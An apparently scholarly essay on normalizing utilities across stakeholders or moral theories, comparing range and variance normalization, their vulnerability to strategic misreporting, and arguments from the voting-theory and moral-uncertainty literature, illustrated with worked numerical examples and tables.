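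Range normalization leaves such a report unchanged. Each pair adds the same amount to one option's c that it subtracts from the other's, so the c(x) sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, at least one option gets 1 and at least one gets 0, and the report already spans the scale. A report made of ones and zeros is an approval ballot. Dhillon and Mertens saw this consequence of their own rule, and remarked that it seems to amount to approval voting except perhaps with very few voters. (The same c(x) also determine the best lie under variance normalization, where the limit on reports is different.)

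The best report depends only on the ratios between the pivotal chances q(x, y). In a group of a million, every q(x, y) is tiny, but multiplying them all by a thousand would not change the best report.

If every pair is equally likely to be decisive, c(x) is proportional to u(x) minus the stakeholder's average reward over all the options, so the cut-off is that average. Ana's average is 0.57. Someone with her preferences and no idea how others will vote should therefore score B at 1, which is the opposite of what she did against Ben. Her general rule comes from

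c(B) = 0.7 × q(B, C) − 0.3 × q(A, B)

She should score B at 0 if a close race between A and B is more than 7/3 times as likely as one between B and C, and at 1 otherwise. She never has reason to change her scores for A or C, because c(A) is always positive and c(C) is always negative.

With four or more options, the best report can skip an option. Weber's example is a voter who ranks four candidates 1, 2, 3, 4 and thinks that the only possible close races are 1 against 2 and 3 against 4. This voter should approve 1 and 3, because a point for 2 could only help it beat 1, while a point for 3 could only help it beat 4. Such beliefs are odd, and Weber shows that the voter never skips an option if each option's relative chance of being in contention is the same whichever rival it faces. Then the cut-off is again an average of the rewards, this time weighted by how likely each option is to be in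 contention.

### What honesty costs

The same formula shows how much influence a stakeholder loses by reporting honestly. An honest report yields the sum of u(x) × c(x), and the best report yields the sum of the positive c(x). If only A and B can win, Ana's c(A) is 0.3q and her c(B) is −0.3q. Her honest report then yields 0.3q − 0.21q = 0.09q, against 0.3q for her best report, so she keeps 30 per cent of her possible influence. Whenever only two options can win, the share an honest stakeholder keeps equals the gap between the scores they give those options. Someone who honestly scores them 0.95 and 0.9 has a twentieth of the influence of someone who reports 1 and 0.

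A stakeholder who has no idea which options are in contention loses much less by reporting honestly. If every pair of options is equally likely to be pivotal, Ana's c(x) for A, B and C are 1.3, 0.4 and −1.7 times q. Her honest report gains her 1.58q and her best report 1.7q, so honesty gets her 93 per cent of the possible gain. With a great many options whose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that share falls to two thirds, which is the variance of the rewards (1/12) divided by their average excess over the mean (1/8, counting rewards below the mean as zero). Publishing polls or early totals therefore increases the loss from honest reporting.

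Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, measured a related quantity in simulated elections with six candidates. They changed a faction's votes one voter at a time, starting with whoever stood to gain most, until the winner changed. They recorded the last voter's gain as a percentage of the difference in value to that voter between their favourite and an average candidate. Under approval voting, placing the approval cutoff between the two most popular candidates gained about 10 per cent, even when the baseline ballots already took polls into account. Under plurality voting, where each person names a single candidate, abandoning a favourite for a stronger contender gained 14 per cent.

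Under STAR voting, which adds scores from 0 to 5 and then compares the top two head-to-head, exaggerating scores upwards gained about 2 per cent. Wolk directs an organisation that campaigns for voting reforms of this kind. Wolk and colleagues did not report results for plain range voting, so the approval figure is only a rough guide to it.

### Finer scales and the number of voters

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, prove that giving voters a finer scale makes no difference to the result in large elections. They call a ballot extremal if it distinguishes between at least some of the options and is not a mixture of other available ballots. If two rules add up scores and have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of unit, then they are strategically equivalent: each equilibrium under one rule has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners.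 In an equilibrium, as Myerson and Weber (1993) define it in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, voters act on their beliefs about which races will be close, and the result confirms those beliefs.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the extremal ballots contain only ones and zeros, so range voting is equivalent to approval voting. The proof replaces intermediate scores with a mixture of extreme ones. Suppose that in some equilibrium 1,000 like-minded people score an option at 0.7. They would choose 0.7 only if c(x) is zero, and then 1 or 0 would suit them just as well. If 700 of them report 1 and 300 report 0 instead, the option's total is still 700, so nobody else has a reason to change their ballot.

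The theorem is also a reason against the alternative scale that Sen raised, on which each person's scores add up to 1. The extremal ballots on that scale give the whole 1 to a single option, so strategic voters would turn it into plurality voting, where similar options split their supporters' votes.

Núñez and Laslier state that their results fail in small electorates, where one person's report can visibly change the chances of a close race. A board of five or a household is an electorate of this kind. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to have his usual preferences or to score A, B and C at 0, 0.7 and 1. The table gives the outcome for several scores she might report for B, with her true reward in brackets.

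| Ana's score for B | Usual Ben | Ben who prefers C | Her average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins (1) | A and C tie (0.5) | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | A wins (1) | B wins (0.7) | 0.85 |
| 0.7 (honest) | B wins (0.7) | B wins (0.7) | 0.70 |
| 1 | B wins (0.7) | B wins (0.7) | 0.70 |

Her best report still misstates her score for B, but only moderately. Any score for B between 0.3 and 0.6 is low enough to let A beat B in one case and high enough to let B beat C in the other.

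Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, three candidates and grades of 0, 1 and 2. Two voters value the candidates at 0, 6 and 1. In equilibrium, each of the two gives the third candidate the middle grade, for an average payoff of 1.11, while either extreme grade would bring only 1. Still, moderate reports may not much change who can win. *Overstating* finds that adding grades to the scale does not significantly alter the set of possible winners, even in small elections.

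### How often a group could gain by lying

Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, estimated how often a group of voters could change the result in their own favour by lying together. Honest range ballots in the simulations are range-normalized, so honest range voting there is exactly relative utilitarianism. For each election, the program found the honest winner and then the voters who preferred some challenger to that winner. It changed their ballots to give the challenger 1 and every other candidate 0, and checked whether the challenger now won.

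Some of the elections came from the American National Election Studies, surveys that asked respondents between 1968 and 2008 to rate politicians from 0 to 100. Others came from a spatial model that placed 99 voters and the candidates at random in a space of four political issues and assumed voters prefer candidates close to them. The table gives the share of elections in which some group could gain.

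| Rule | Survey, 3 candidates | Survey, 6 candidates | Spatial, 3 candidates | Spatial, 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 59% | 93% | 47% | 92% |
| Approval voting | 58% | 88% | 47% | 85% |
| Plurality voting | 29% | 70% | 21% | 74% |
| Instant runoff | 3% | 22% | 3% | 19% |

Green-Armytage found range voting among the rules most vulnerable to misreporting, and the lies needed were simple. Giving the challenger the top score and the honest winner (the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly) the bottom one worked in practically every case where any lie could. In the three-candidate survey elections, lowering the honest winner's score alone was enough in 45 per cent of cases, and raising the challenger's score alone was enough in 22 per cent.

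These percentages apply when the liars coordinate perfectly and everyone else stays honest, as in the case where Ana's side needs only 29 per cent of the group. They are little guide to what happens once Ben's side responds. Green-Armytage also notes that the frequency of opportunities does not show how often voters would take them or how much harm would follow.

### How voters use a grading scale

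When nothing depends on their grades, most people use the middle of the scale. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, ran an experiment during the first round of the 2017 French presidential election. At two polling stations in Hérouville-Saint-Clair in Normandy, 661 volunteers who had just cast their official votes graded the eleven candidates on a randomly assigned scale of either 0 to 3 or 0 to 5, and also filled in an approval ballot.

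Only 11.7 per cent of ballots on the shorter scale and 4.5 per cent on the longer one used just the top and bottom grades. Counting only the five major candidates, the shares were 18 and 8.7 per cent. Many voters did not use the whole scale. On the longer scale, 35 per cent gave no candidate the top grade, compared with 16 per cent on the shorter one.

Range normalization would make up for part of this restraint. If a voter's grades run from 0 to 3 on a five-point scale, stretching them restores the unused two fifths of the range. It does not help a voter who honestly places a front-runner in the middle of the scale. Baujard and colleagues count it against longer scales that people with similar opinions end up with different influence depending on how strategically they grade.

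The experiment probably understates how much people would exaggerate in a real election. The ballots decided nothing, and the voters were new to the method. Baujard and colleagues expect more strategic behaviour if a country adopted it, because parties and the media would explain how to use it. Stakeholders with money at stake or repeated chances to learn would presumably also behave more strategically.

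### When everyone exaggerates

Supporters of range scoring can reply that if everybody exaggerates, the result is approval voting, which many people defend. Laslier's *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (2006) gives one of the stronger defences. It assumes many voters and a small, independent chance that each vote goes unrecorded. A candidate is then far more likely to be in a close race with the expected winner than with anyone else. A voter therefore does best to approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and to approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. If Ana expects B to win with A second, she approves only A. If she expects C to win, she approves both A and B.

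Such ballots never skip a candidate, and Laslier proves that the rule then elects the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, whenever one exists. This result depends on his model, and he acknowledges that earlier work with De Sinopoli and Dutta found approval elections with equilibria in which voters skip candidates or the Condorcet winner loses. Richard Niemi also objected in 1984 that the rule practically encourages people to vote strategically, because several approval ballots are honest for the same voter.

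Weber describes a case where approval voting protects a divided majority. Two groups each make up 30 per cent of the voters. One values three candidates at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 9, 10 and 0. The remaining 40 per cent care only for the third candidate. Under plurality voting, one equilibrium has the majority split its vote, and the third candidate wins. Under approval voting, no equilibrium makes the third candidate the sole likely winner, though in one all three finish about level. If all voters honestly reported range-normalized scores, the first two candidates would each average 0.57 and the third 0.40, so the third would lose.

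How much the group loses depends on what voters know. Weber measures a rule by its improvement over picking at random, as a share of the improvement from always picking the option with the highest average reward. With three options, a large electorate, and rewards drawn independently and uniformly from a fixed range, approval voting achieves 87.5 per cent when voters know nothing about each other. Borda's rule achieves 86.6 per cent and plurality 75 per cent.

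Honest range-normalized ballots would do a little better. In a large electorate, Weber's measure equals the correlation between scores and rewards, each measured from the voter's own average. Summed over the three options, the squared differences from that average have a mean of 5/9 for the scores and 1/6 for the rewards, and the products of the differences have a mean of 5/18. The correlation is (5/18) / √(5/9 × 1/6), or 91.3 per cent. Under these assumptions, universal exaggeration lowers Weber's measure by less than four percentage points.

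The loss can be much larger when people know which options are in contention. Suppose 60 people score A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, while 40 score them at 0.1, 1 and 0. Honest totals are 64 for A and 94 for B. If everyone follows Laslier's rule, the 60 approve only A and the 40 approve only B, so A wins by 60 to 40. The result would be the same if the 60 had valued B at 0.1 instead of 0.9, because the rule uses only the order of each person's preferences. Voters who don't know which options are in contention reveal slightly more, since their approvals show which options they consider better than average.

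The lost information also matters if the available options change after people have reported. If A becomes unavailable, the 60 people's ballots of 1, 0 and 0 give B no more support than C, although all 60 think B is nearly as good as A.

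## Variance normalization

Range normalization sets a stakeholder's scale from the worst and best options alone. Variance normalization uses every option, by replacing each reward u(x) with

(u(x) − mean) / standard deviation

Variance normalization subtracts a stakeholder's mean reward over the options from each of their rewards, then divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Each stakeholder's resulting z-scores have mean 0 and variance 1. When the group adds scores, only the division affects how the options rank, because subtracting the means shifts every option's total by the same amount. Some z-scores are always negative, so most power means other than the plain average need a different zero point first.

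Ana's rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 for A, B and C have a mean of 0.567 and a standard deviation of 0.419, so her z-scores are 1.03, 0.32 and −1.35. Ben's rewards of 0.6, 1 and 0 give z-scores of 0.16, 1.14 and −1.30. The totals are 1.20 for A, 1.45 for B and −2.65 for C, so B wins, as it does under range normalization. Ana's full range counts 0.98 times as much as Ben's, close to the equal weight that range normalization gives them.

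They agree partly because the calculation counts A, B and C equally. Nothing in Ana's or Ben's preferences implies that each option should count for a third. Means and variances are averages, so variance normalization needs a measure, which is a set of weights over the options that adds up to 1, whereas range normalization needs only the list of options. Recent work on language models chooses the measure in different ways. *DARC* (2026) takes the mean and standard deviation over the candidate answers to a single prompt, while *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) estimates them once from a fixed reference set and then freezes them.

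### The principle of equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make the main argument for variance normalization. They mainly consider a person who gives each of several moral theories some credence, meaning a probability of being right. The principle of equal say is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the person's decisions.

One argument for variance normalization compares two versions of utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If we set the two scales so that the theories agree about worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice about population, because its differences are much larger in a world of billions. If we set them to agree about worlds containing 10^100 people, average utilitarianism almost always prevails. Either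 choice favors one theory, but a normalization is supposed to be neutral.

The abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* claims that variance normalization gives equal say to "all individuals or theories". Fairness is the obvious reason for wanting equal influence, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) concede in *Moral Uncertainty* that nobody can be unfair to a theory, so in that respect the principle fits people better. It fits them worse in another respect, because people can misreport their preferences and theories can't.

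The phrase "equal say" does not determine a scale unless we specify what counts as influence. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* lists the same argument in favour of the scale that Sen raised, on which each voter spreads one unit of utility over the options and so has "equal" say.

The principle of equal say also faces an objection. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what well-off people owe to the poor and in Dudeism, a religion based on a film character whose main teaching is to take it easy. Such a person should surely give more time and money to helping others than to bowling, but equal say gives Dudeism as much influence as Singer's view. The clinic example raises the same complaint, and variance normalization does not resolve it there, because with only two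 sites it gives the same result as range normalization. Without good outside evidence about stakes, though, it is hard to say whose larger stakes the principle ignores.

### Two-level and outlier preferences

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against range normalization by comparing two shapes of preference, bipolar and outlier. Suppose Ida and Omar are choosing among six options. Ida has bipolar preferences. She thinks three options are good and three are bad, so her scores are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Omar has outlier preferences. He has one favourite, one option he dreads and four in between that he likes equally, so his scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

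Ida and Omar both have a range of 1, but Ida usually has more at stake. Nine of the fifteen pairs of options differ by a full point for her, while for Omar one pair differs by a full point and eight by half a point. Variance normalization makes up for some of this. Omar's standard deviation is 0.29 and Ida's is 0.5, so dividing each person's rewards by their standard deviation enlarges his differences by a factor of 1.73 relative to hers. With 100 options, 98 of them in Omar's middle group and Ida's still split evenly, the factor would be about 7.

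Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as a fall from the best world to the worst is on the utilitarian one. If her family has four members and each counts as one life, saving them is worth four parts in twenty billion of that fall. So under range normalization, Sophie should tell the truth. They add that she should do so even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent. On these figures, the expected harm of the lie would still be fifty times its expected benefit.

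That result does seem absurd, but variance normalization avoids it only under some measures. The two levels of a two-level reward function are always at least two standard deviations apart, so the lie loses at least 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 on the absolutist side. It gains 0.99 × 4/s on the utilitarian side, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, counted in lives. The gain exceeds the loss only if s is below 198. An option ten billion lives away from the average adds 10^20 times its weight to the variance, so all such extreme options together must have a weight below about 4 in 10^16. A measure could well make them that rare, but then avoiding the absurd result depends on the choice of measure.

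The example also assumes broad normalization, where the scale covers every decision that might arise. If the only options are lying and telling the truth, narrow range normalization gives lying 0.99 and honesty 0.01, and Sophie lies. The paper prefers the broad version, but MacAskill and colleagues lean towards the narrow one in their book. Under the narrow version, Sophie's choice at the door is not evidence against range normalization.

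A similar comparison of shapes gives a clearer argument against Sen's scale, which treats the two people in the ten-option example very unequally even though their rewards are mirror images of each other. Range and variance normalization both treat them alike.

### Influence as distance from indifference

Cases like these only suggest an answer, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two ways to define influence precisely. The first is geometric. It represents each stakeholder's reward function as a point, with the reward for option A on one axis and the reward for option B on the other. A stakeholder who is indifferent between A and B lies on the diagonal, where the two rewards are equal. They add the same amount to both options' totals, so they have no influence on which total is higher. Shrinking any stakeholder's reward function moves their point towards the diagonal and reduces their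 influence.

This suggests measuring influence by the distance to the diagonal, the line of points that give every option the same reward. Stakeholders then have equal say if they all start on this line, indifferent between the options, and move the same distance away from it. The same definition works with more options, which add dimensions to the picture.

We measure the distance from a stakeholder's reward function u to the closest indifferent one, which gives the same reward c to every option. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of (u(x) − c)² over all options, and it is smallest when c is the stakeholder's mean reward. For Ana, c is 0.567 and the distance is 0.726, which is her standard deviation of 0.419 times √3. With n options the factor is √n. The paper's appendix omits this factor, but it is the same for everyone on a fixed list of options, so equal distances still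 mean equal variances.

Other definitions of distance give other rules. If the distance between two reward functions is the largest difference between them on any single option, the best c is halfway between the stakeholder's lowest and highest rewards, and the distance is half the range. Making the distances equal across stakeholders then gives range normalization. If the distance is the sum of the differences over all the options, the best c is the median, and making the distances equal gives every stakeholder the same mean absolute deviation from the median. The table applies all three rules to Ida and Omar.

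| Definition of distance | Ida | Omar | Omar's unit relative to Ida's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Euclidean | 1.22 | 0.71 | 1.73 |
| Sum of differences | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The argument narrows the choice of rule but doesn't settle it, because a family of distances gives rules between one that ignores Omar's middling options and one that triples his unit because of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that Euclidean distance "is not obviously correct" here and that this argument alone is not enough to establish variance normalization. Their reason for using Euclidean distance is that it alone treats all directions in the space equally. I don't find this very persuasive. All three distances already treat the options alike, since swapping the names of two options changes none of them. Euclidean distance also stays the same when we rotate the space so that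 its axes no longer stand for single options, and it is hard to see why a fair share of influence should require that.

### Influence as voting power

The other argument measures influence by what a stakeholder can expect to achieve. In voting theory, a person's voting power is the probability that their vote decides the outcome, assuming all combinations of other people's votes are equally likely. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues adapt this to normalized rewards by slightly increasing one stakeholder's weight in the group's total and asking how much difference this is likely to make.

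Suppose the group's total puts y slightly ahead of x, and the stakeholder prefers x. Extra weight on the stakeholder's scores reverses the order only if y's lead is smaller than that weight times the stakeholder's gap between x and y. For a tiny weight, the probability of this is proportional to the gap, and changes that involve three options at once are rare enough to ignore. If others' preferences are completely unknown, so that every pair of options is equally likely to be close, the total probability of changing the outcome is proportional to the sum of the stakeholder's gaps over all pairs. This version of equal say therefore equalizes the mean absolute difference between options rather than the variance. Ida's gaps add up to 9 and Omar's to 5, so Omar's unit would have to be 1.8 times hers.

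To get variance, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also count how much each change is worth. Utilitarians care far more about getting their way when a million lives are at stake than when the choice is about a pinprick. The size of a gap therefore affects both the chance of a reversal and its benefit, so the expected gain is proportional to the sum of squared gaps. That sum equals n² times the variance. Ana's squared gaps are 0.09, 0.49 and 1, which add up to 1.58, or 9 × 0.1756. The same 1.58 measured the gain from her honest range ballot when every pair was equally likely to be decisive.

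The benefit has to be measured in some unit, and a reward function has no natural one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require that the scale used to make the decision also be used to measure the benefit, and prove that, under their assumptions, only variance normalization then gives everyone the same expected gain. The result depends on this requirement. Suppose we measured Ida's and Omar's benefits on the 0 to 1 scale and adjusted only the weight of their reports. Ida's squared gaps add up to 9 and Omar's to 3, so equal gains would require a unit three times as large for Omar, instead of the 1.73 times that variance normalization gives.

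Using z-scores to compare what Ida and Omar gain also assumes that a standard deviation is worth the same to each of them, which is the kind of claim a common scale was meant to establish. The version based only on the probability of changing the outcome avoids this assumption, because a probability means the same for everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to include the benefit, but the simpler version seems to assume less when stakeholders' rewards have no outside measure.

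Both versions assume ignorance about the other stakeholders. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of how agents with different values might compromise, describes these assumptions as "relatively strong". They suit a rule chosen long before anyone knows who will use it, but they suit a committee poorly because its members usually know which options could win. If only A and B can win, a stakeholder's influence depends on the gap between their scores for those two, and after variance normalization that gap is 0.72 for Ana and 0.97 for Ben. If the contest is between two of Omar's four middle options, he has no influence under any scale.

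The same study also warns that variance normalization can leave one party expecting to lose from the compromise, even when everyone has equal influence beforehand. If the group already had option A, for instance, Ana would lose by agreeing to add z-scores, because B would replace A.

### How middling options enlarge the other differences

Adding an option that a stakeholder scores near their mean lowers the variance, because it adds little to the sum of squared distances from the mean but raises the number of options. Dividing by the smaller standard deviation then increases the normalized differences between the original options. Adding m options at exactly the stakeholder's mean to a list of n multiplies those differences by √((n + m)/n). For example, adding three such options to Ana's three would make her preference for A over B count 1.41 times as much.

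This can change the decision. Suppose someone adds options E and F to Ana and Ben's list. Ana rates both at 0.6, close to her mean. Ben rates E at 0 and F at 1.

| | A | B | C | E | F | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.325 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.449 |
| Sum of z-scores, A to C only | 1.20 | 1.45 | −2.65 | – | – | – |
| Sum of z-scores, all five | 1.47 | 1.44 | −2.94 | −1.10 | 1.13 | – |

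Ana's standard deviation has fallen from 0.419 to 0.325, and Ben's has risen from 0.411 to 0.449. Her normalized preference for A over B has therefore risen from 0.72 to 0.92, while his for B over A has fallen from 0.97 to 0.89, so A wins. Neither has changed any reward for A, B or C, and neither E nor F comes close to winning.

Under range normalization, B would still win, because both additions lie within everyone's existing range. An option like D, which Ben rated at −10, can distort either rule. People can therefore manipulate variance normalization with ordinary-looking proposals as well as outrageous ones, but a single outrageous option among many affects a standard deviation less than a range.

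### Duplicates and the choice of measure

Suppose that B comes in twelve colours and nobody cares about colour. If each colour counts as a separate option, the standard deviation falls to 0.202 for Ana and 0.270 for Ben. It falls further for Ana because she puts B nearer to the middle than Ben does. After normalization, Ana's preference for A over B is worth 1.489 and Ben's preference for B over A is worth 1.482, so A wins, although B won when it was listed once. With eleven colours, A and B tie.

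MacAskill and colleagues raise the problem with an example in which one theory scores four options at 18, 16, 6 and 0 and another scores them at 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the last option turns out to be two morally identical options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and renormalizing reduces the second theory's influence.

They address this with the measure. Splitting an option in two also splits its weight, so if the original had a weight of a quarter, each version gets an eighth and both variances stay at 54. In the twelve-colour case, the versions of B would share B's original weight of a third, and B would win again. A measure also allows for infinitely many options, and for many reward functions with no best or worst option, such as those over income, provided that extreme values have small enough weights.

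Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the weights from the decision-maker's prior, the probabilities held before any evidence came in, as with the menus in broad normalization. This keeps the scale from shifting each time the person learns something. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, finds it implausible that the right choice now should depend on past probabilities, and repeats Pivato's complaint that the measure is an ad hoc addition that its proponents give no independent reason for.

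Gustafsson also shows that the answer to duplicates is incomplete. Splitting an option keeps its total weight the same, but adding a duplicate to the menu increases it, because the original and the duplicate together have a higher prior probability than the original alone. If the scale covers only the available options, adding a second version of B can therefore still change the variance. Someone could stipulate that equivalent options always share one weight, but they would then have to decide in every case which options are equivalent for everybody.

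A group of stakeholders must also decide whose prior to use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that this problem is not special to variance normalization. When people disagree about probabilities, no method can both respect their unanimous preferences and keep the group's own preferences coherent, so anyone who combines preferences must already fix one set of probabilities. That is a reasonable reply for a theory of what the right decision is, but in practice somebody still has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine the result. Ana and Ben's group chooses B when A, B and C have equal weights, but it chooses A when B has six sevenths of the weight and A and C split the rest equally, as it did with twelve colours.

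### Stuart Armstrong's assessment

Stuart Armstrong worked on the question with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but came away less convinced. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong writes that the work failed "in a certain sense", because none of the normalizations they studied was clearly superior to the others in every way. Armstrong was surprised by how well the crudest one, range normalization, did. It is the only one of the five rules compared that is unaffected by duplicates when there is no measure to correct for them.

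Armstrong was more worried that an irrelevant detail can change how much a stakeholder's reward counts. Suppose the group is choosing a policy, which specifies an action for each situation. Rain and dry weather are equally likely, and there are two possible actions in each. Ana cares only about the action in the rain and Ben only about the action when it is dry, and for each of them the better action is worth 1 and the worse one 0. If the four policies are weighted equally, Ana's and Ben's expected rewards each have a variance of 0.0625. Now suppose that on dry days the group also notices whether a form is in blue or black ink, with equal chances, and can act differently for each colour. This makes eight policies. Ana's variance is unchanged, but Ben's halves to 0.031, because a policy that gets only one colour right gives him an intermediate reward. After normalization, a unit of Ben's reward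 therefore counts 41 per cent more relative to Ana's than it did before. Range normalization gives the same result with or without the ink.

For Armstrong, this means that under variance normalization we cannot set aside facts everybody agrees are irrelevant. Adjusting the measure over policies could again fix this, but we would have to list those facts in advance. Armstrong still doubted range normalization, since it is unclear why a stakeholder's worst possible outcome should matter so much. The rule Armstrong liked best equalizes the distance from the average option to the best one across stakeholders, but it fails the test of mirror-image preferences.

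A commenter on Armstrong's post argues that when there are too many options or policies to list, variance is more practical than a rule based on the best and worst ones. A sample may miss those extremes, and someone who searches for them can exploit the rule. Variance is much easier to estimate from a random sample. The sampling process also sets the measure, because it determines how much each kind of option counts.

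## Misreporting under variance normalization when scores are added

Range normalization limits each score separately, so a stakeholder can move one option to the top or bottom of the scale without affecting her other scores. Variance normalization limits the spread of the whole report, so if Ana exaggerates one difference between options, her standard deviation rises, and dividing by it shrinks her other differences. This is why people sometimes call variance normalization strategyproof, provided that all stakeholders agree about which outcomes are likely.

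In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong credits Cotton-Barratt with a similar result, that the rule resists lying, in a certain sense, if a stakeholder doesn't know what the others want. Armstrong adds that no normalization is immune to lying in general, unless it makes one person a dictator or overrides unanimous preferences. Shared beliefs alone aren't enough to prevent misreporting, because if everyone agrees that only A and B can win, Ana and Ben both gain by it.

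### When the truth is the best report

Under range scoring, the expected gain from a report r was the sum over pairs of options of q(x, y) × (r(x) − r(y)) × (u(x) − u(y)), where u gives the true rewards and q(x, y) is the pivotal chance for x and y. The same formula holds here. Let w(x) be the weight of option x in the variance, and suppose that for some constant k

q(x, y) = k × w(x) × w(y)

for every pair. The gain is then k times the covariance of r and u, which is the weighted average of r × u minus the product of the two weighted averages. (Multiplying out the brackets and summing over all pairs gives exactly this.) The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations, and that it reaches this limit only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Normalization fixes the standard deviation of r at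 1, so the largest possible gain is k times the standard deviation of u. Only the true z-scores achieve it.

With equal weights, the condition means that every pair of options is equally likely to be decisive. The table gives the gain from each of Ana's reports on that assumption, as a share of the best possible gain under the same rule.

| Ana's report for A, B and C | Range normalization | Variance normalization |
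|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.7, 0 (honest) | 93% | 100% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 100% | 96% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 76% | 73% |

If some pairs are more likely than others to be decisive, the weights have to change to keep honesty best. With three options, suitable weights exist whenever every pair has some chance of being decisive. If a close race between A and B is nine times as likely as either of the other two, the weights are 9/19 each for A and B and 1/19 for C. With four options there are six pairs but only four weights, so for most sets of beliefs no weights work. Suitable weights exist only for beliefs with the regularity under which Weber's approval voters never skip an option. No weights work for Weber's voter who expects a close race only between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4. All four options would need positive weights, which would suit only a voter who also saw some chance of a close race between 1 and 3.

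*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) analyses a voting rule for which the condition can be derived. The rule adds up the votes for each option and draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each option's total (softmax). If p(x) is the chance that x wins, a small extra vote for x lowers the chance of each other option y by p(x) × p(y) per unit, and raises the chance of x by the sum of those amounts. The pivotal chances therefore have the product form, with the winning chances as weights. This makes the remark about shared beliefs precise. If the group chooses by such a lottery, everyone agrees on each option's chance of winning, and the variance uses those chances as weights, then a stakeholder with a small influence on the result does best to report honestly.

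This is demanding, because a lottery sometimes picks a poor option by design, and somebody has to know the winning chances before collecting the reports that determine them. The rule that Monroe and Waggoner study doesn't use such weights. Voters pay for their votes, and the best number of votes for an option depends on its chance of winning as well as its value, so voters don't vote truthfully in equilibrium. With two options, the group's welfare in the worst equilibrium still approaches the best possible as the group grows.

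### The best lie

When beliefs don't fit the weights, a point for option x is still worth c(x), the sum over y of q(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)). The stakeholder chooses the report r with mean 0 and variance 1 that maximizes the sum of r(x) × c(x). By Cauchy-Schwarz again, the best report is proportional to c(x)/w(x), or to c(x) if the weights are equal. It therefore depends on the size of c(x) as well as its sign, whereas under range normalization only the sign matters.

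Suppose Ana believes that only A and B can win. Her c(x) for A, B and C are then 0.3q, −0.3q and 0, so her best report is 1.22, −1.22 and 0. This raises the gap between A and B from 0.72 when she is honest to 2.45, and A wins easily if Ben is honest. The report also ranks C, her least favorite, above B. She doesn't need to exaggerate this much, because any score for B below 0.6 on her 0 to 1 scale is enough to make A win, the same threshold as under range normalization.

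If Ben reasons the same way, he reports −1.22, 1.22 and 0. All three totals are then 0, so C, the last choice of both, has a one in three chance of winning. Under range normalization, only A and B tied when both buried.

The gain from lying grows with the number of options. Suppose there are m equally weighted options and only two can win. The best report puts one of them at +a, the other at −a and everything else at 0. The variance is 2a²/m, which has to equal 1, so a is √(m/2) and the reported gap between the two contenders is

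2a = √(2m)

Suppose a stakeholder's true rewards are evenly spaced and they rank the two contenders next to each other. With 10 options, the rewards 0 to 9 have a standard deviation of 2.87, so the normalized gap between the contenders under honest reporting is 1/2.87 = 0.35.

| Number of options | Honest gap, variance | False gap, variance | Factor, variance | Factor, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
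| 3 | 1.22 | 2.45 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.47 | 12.8 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 14.14 | 408 | 99 |

The factor is √(m(m² − 1)/6) under variance normalization, which grows roughly as m to the power 1.5, and m − 1 under range normalization. With 10 options, one liar outweighs 12 honest people whose rankings run the other way under variance normalization, but outweighs only 8 and ties with 9 under range normalization. Under variance normalization, a lie also helps in a contest between the stakeholder's best and worst options, the one case where it doesn't help under range normalization. With 10 options, the lie widens that gap from 3.13 to 4.47.

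Variance normalization enlarges Omar's outlier preferences relative to Ida's. Ida's best lie is to report preferences with the same shape as his, which get the same enlargement, and nothing in her report would reveal the lie.

### How uneven beliefs have to be

Certainty that only two options can win is an extreme case, so the next table varies how much likelier a close race between the two contenders is than one between any other pair. It shows the share of the best possible gain that a stakeholder still gets by reporting honestly. There are still 10 evenly spaced options and equal weights, and the contenders are the two options in the middle of the stakeholder's ranking.

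| Relative chance of a race between the two | Variance normalization | Range normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Same as any other pair | 100% | 73% |
| 10 times | 99% | 69% |
| 100 times | 59% | 46% |
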